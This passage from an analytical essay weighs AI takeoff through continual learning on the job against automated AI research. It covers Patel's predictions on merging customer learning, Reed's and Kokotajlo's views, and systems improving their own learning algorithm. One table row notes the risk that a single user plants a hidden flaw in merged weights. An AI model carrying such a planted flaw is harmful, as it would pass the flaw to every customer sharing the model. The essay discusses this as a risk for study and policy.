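These objections are about the bottleneck rather than the explosion itself. If Mowshowitz is right, the explosion might be easier to start, because copies can share notes, tools and examples without averaging weights. But a shared library helps only if each copy can find the right entry and use it, which is less likely for skills that depend on practice.

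### Patel's eight predictions

In August 2026, Patel predicted what will change once continual learning works. Some of his predictions require a company to merge what its model learns from different customers, but others only require each customer's copy to improve.

| Prediction | Does it require merging across customers? |
|---|---|
| A single safety check before release will make less sense than monthly or quarterly inspections | Only if the shared model itself keeps changing |
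| Alignment methods will have to work for weights that keep changing | No, but merging adds the risk that one user plants a hidden flaw for everyone |
| AI systems will differ more from one another | No; merging would reduce the differences |
| Being ahead will bring growing advantages, because more use makes the model smarter | Yes |
| Companies will release their best models sooner | Yes |
| Customers will find it costly to switch to another company's AI | No |
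| Companies will reward customers who allow training on their sessions, and may withhold the best models from the rest | Yes |
| Personalised weights will be much cheaper per user for large organisations | No |

The last prediction depends on how chips process requests. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only if it handles more than 2,400 requests at once with the same weights. A large firm could send that many requests to its own version, but a single user with personal weights might pay over a hundred times as much for computing. This extra expense applies if the new knowledge requires changes to all the weights, but if it fits into a small adapter, users can share the main model.

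The prediction of growing advantages seems to conflict with what Patel wrote eight months earlier, when he expected diminishing returns and no runaway leader. Both could be true for a while if a lead in users matters most when a company has few copies in each job. A company could also keep its customers even if its model is no better than its rivals', because a customer that switched would lose an assistant with months of experience and have to train a new one.

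### Compared with automated AI research

Takeoff through deployment would look different from takeoff through automated AI research, where AI designs better AI inside a company.

| | Learning on the job | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on how soon each job shows its results | Depends on experiments and training runs |
| Visibility | Customers and rivals can watch it happen | The company can keep it secret |
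| Who holds the gains | AI companies with many users, and owners of useful data | AI companies with the best research systems and enough chips |
| What would slow it | Failed merging, slow results, customers who refuse to share data | Too few chips, harder discoveries, lack of real-world practice |

Automated research could be faster than learning on the job because its rounds don't have to wait for a court ruling or a harvest. Learning on the job would probably give more warning if, as Patel expects, imperfect versions of continual learning come first. He also thinks competition would push new models into public use. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from use, Anthropic would lose four months of experience through such a delay. Early release would make progress more visible but leave less time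 for safety tests.

Reed thinks owners of data have more power than they realise, because AI companies would depend on them for practice. He says Ukraine is already using this power, and suggests Europe's experience in science and industry could give it a similar advantage. An AI company could avoid this dependence by running its own business in the industry.

Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to automated AI research and to models that companies use only internally. This goes too far, because his argument is about superintelligence in nearly every field, and he makes an exception for programming. A system that became superhuman only at programming could still do serious damage through hacking, without being used for any other job.

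### When the deployed learner does AI research

AI research is a job, so a system that can learn any job can learn to do AI research. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel raised the separate possibility that such a system could become better than people at AI research and then improve its own learning algorithm. Its update rule would then no longer be fixed, and the growth of its capability could depend on how much each new rule helps it find the next.

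Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the opposite order. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that once AI can do the work of the best programmers, research will speed up so much that flexible learning on the job will soon follow. He gave even odds that AI would have this ability by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. *AI 2027* describes a gradual transition, in which a company fine-tunes its model on new experience every week and later every day.

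Patel finds this order implausible because he doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover the learning algorithm that people have failed to find for most of a century. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people design aeroplanes without being able to fly. Reed makes the more practical objection that researchers in an isolated data centre would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare learning algorithms.

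Deployment could supply those problems. A company could give two versions of a learning algorithm to copies in hundreds of occupations, see which learns faster, and use the better one everywhere. This would give its AI researchers a test that is hard to game. If the new algorithm halved the number of cases needed to learn a job, a support agent that used to need 10,000 calls would need 5,000. But an AI consultant would still have to wait two years to see whether its first reorganisation had worked.
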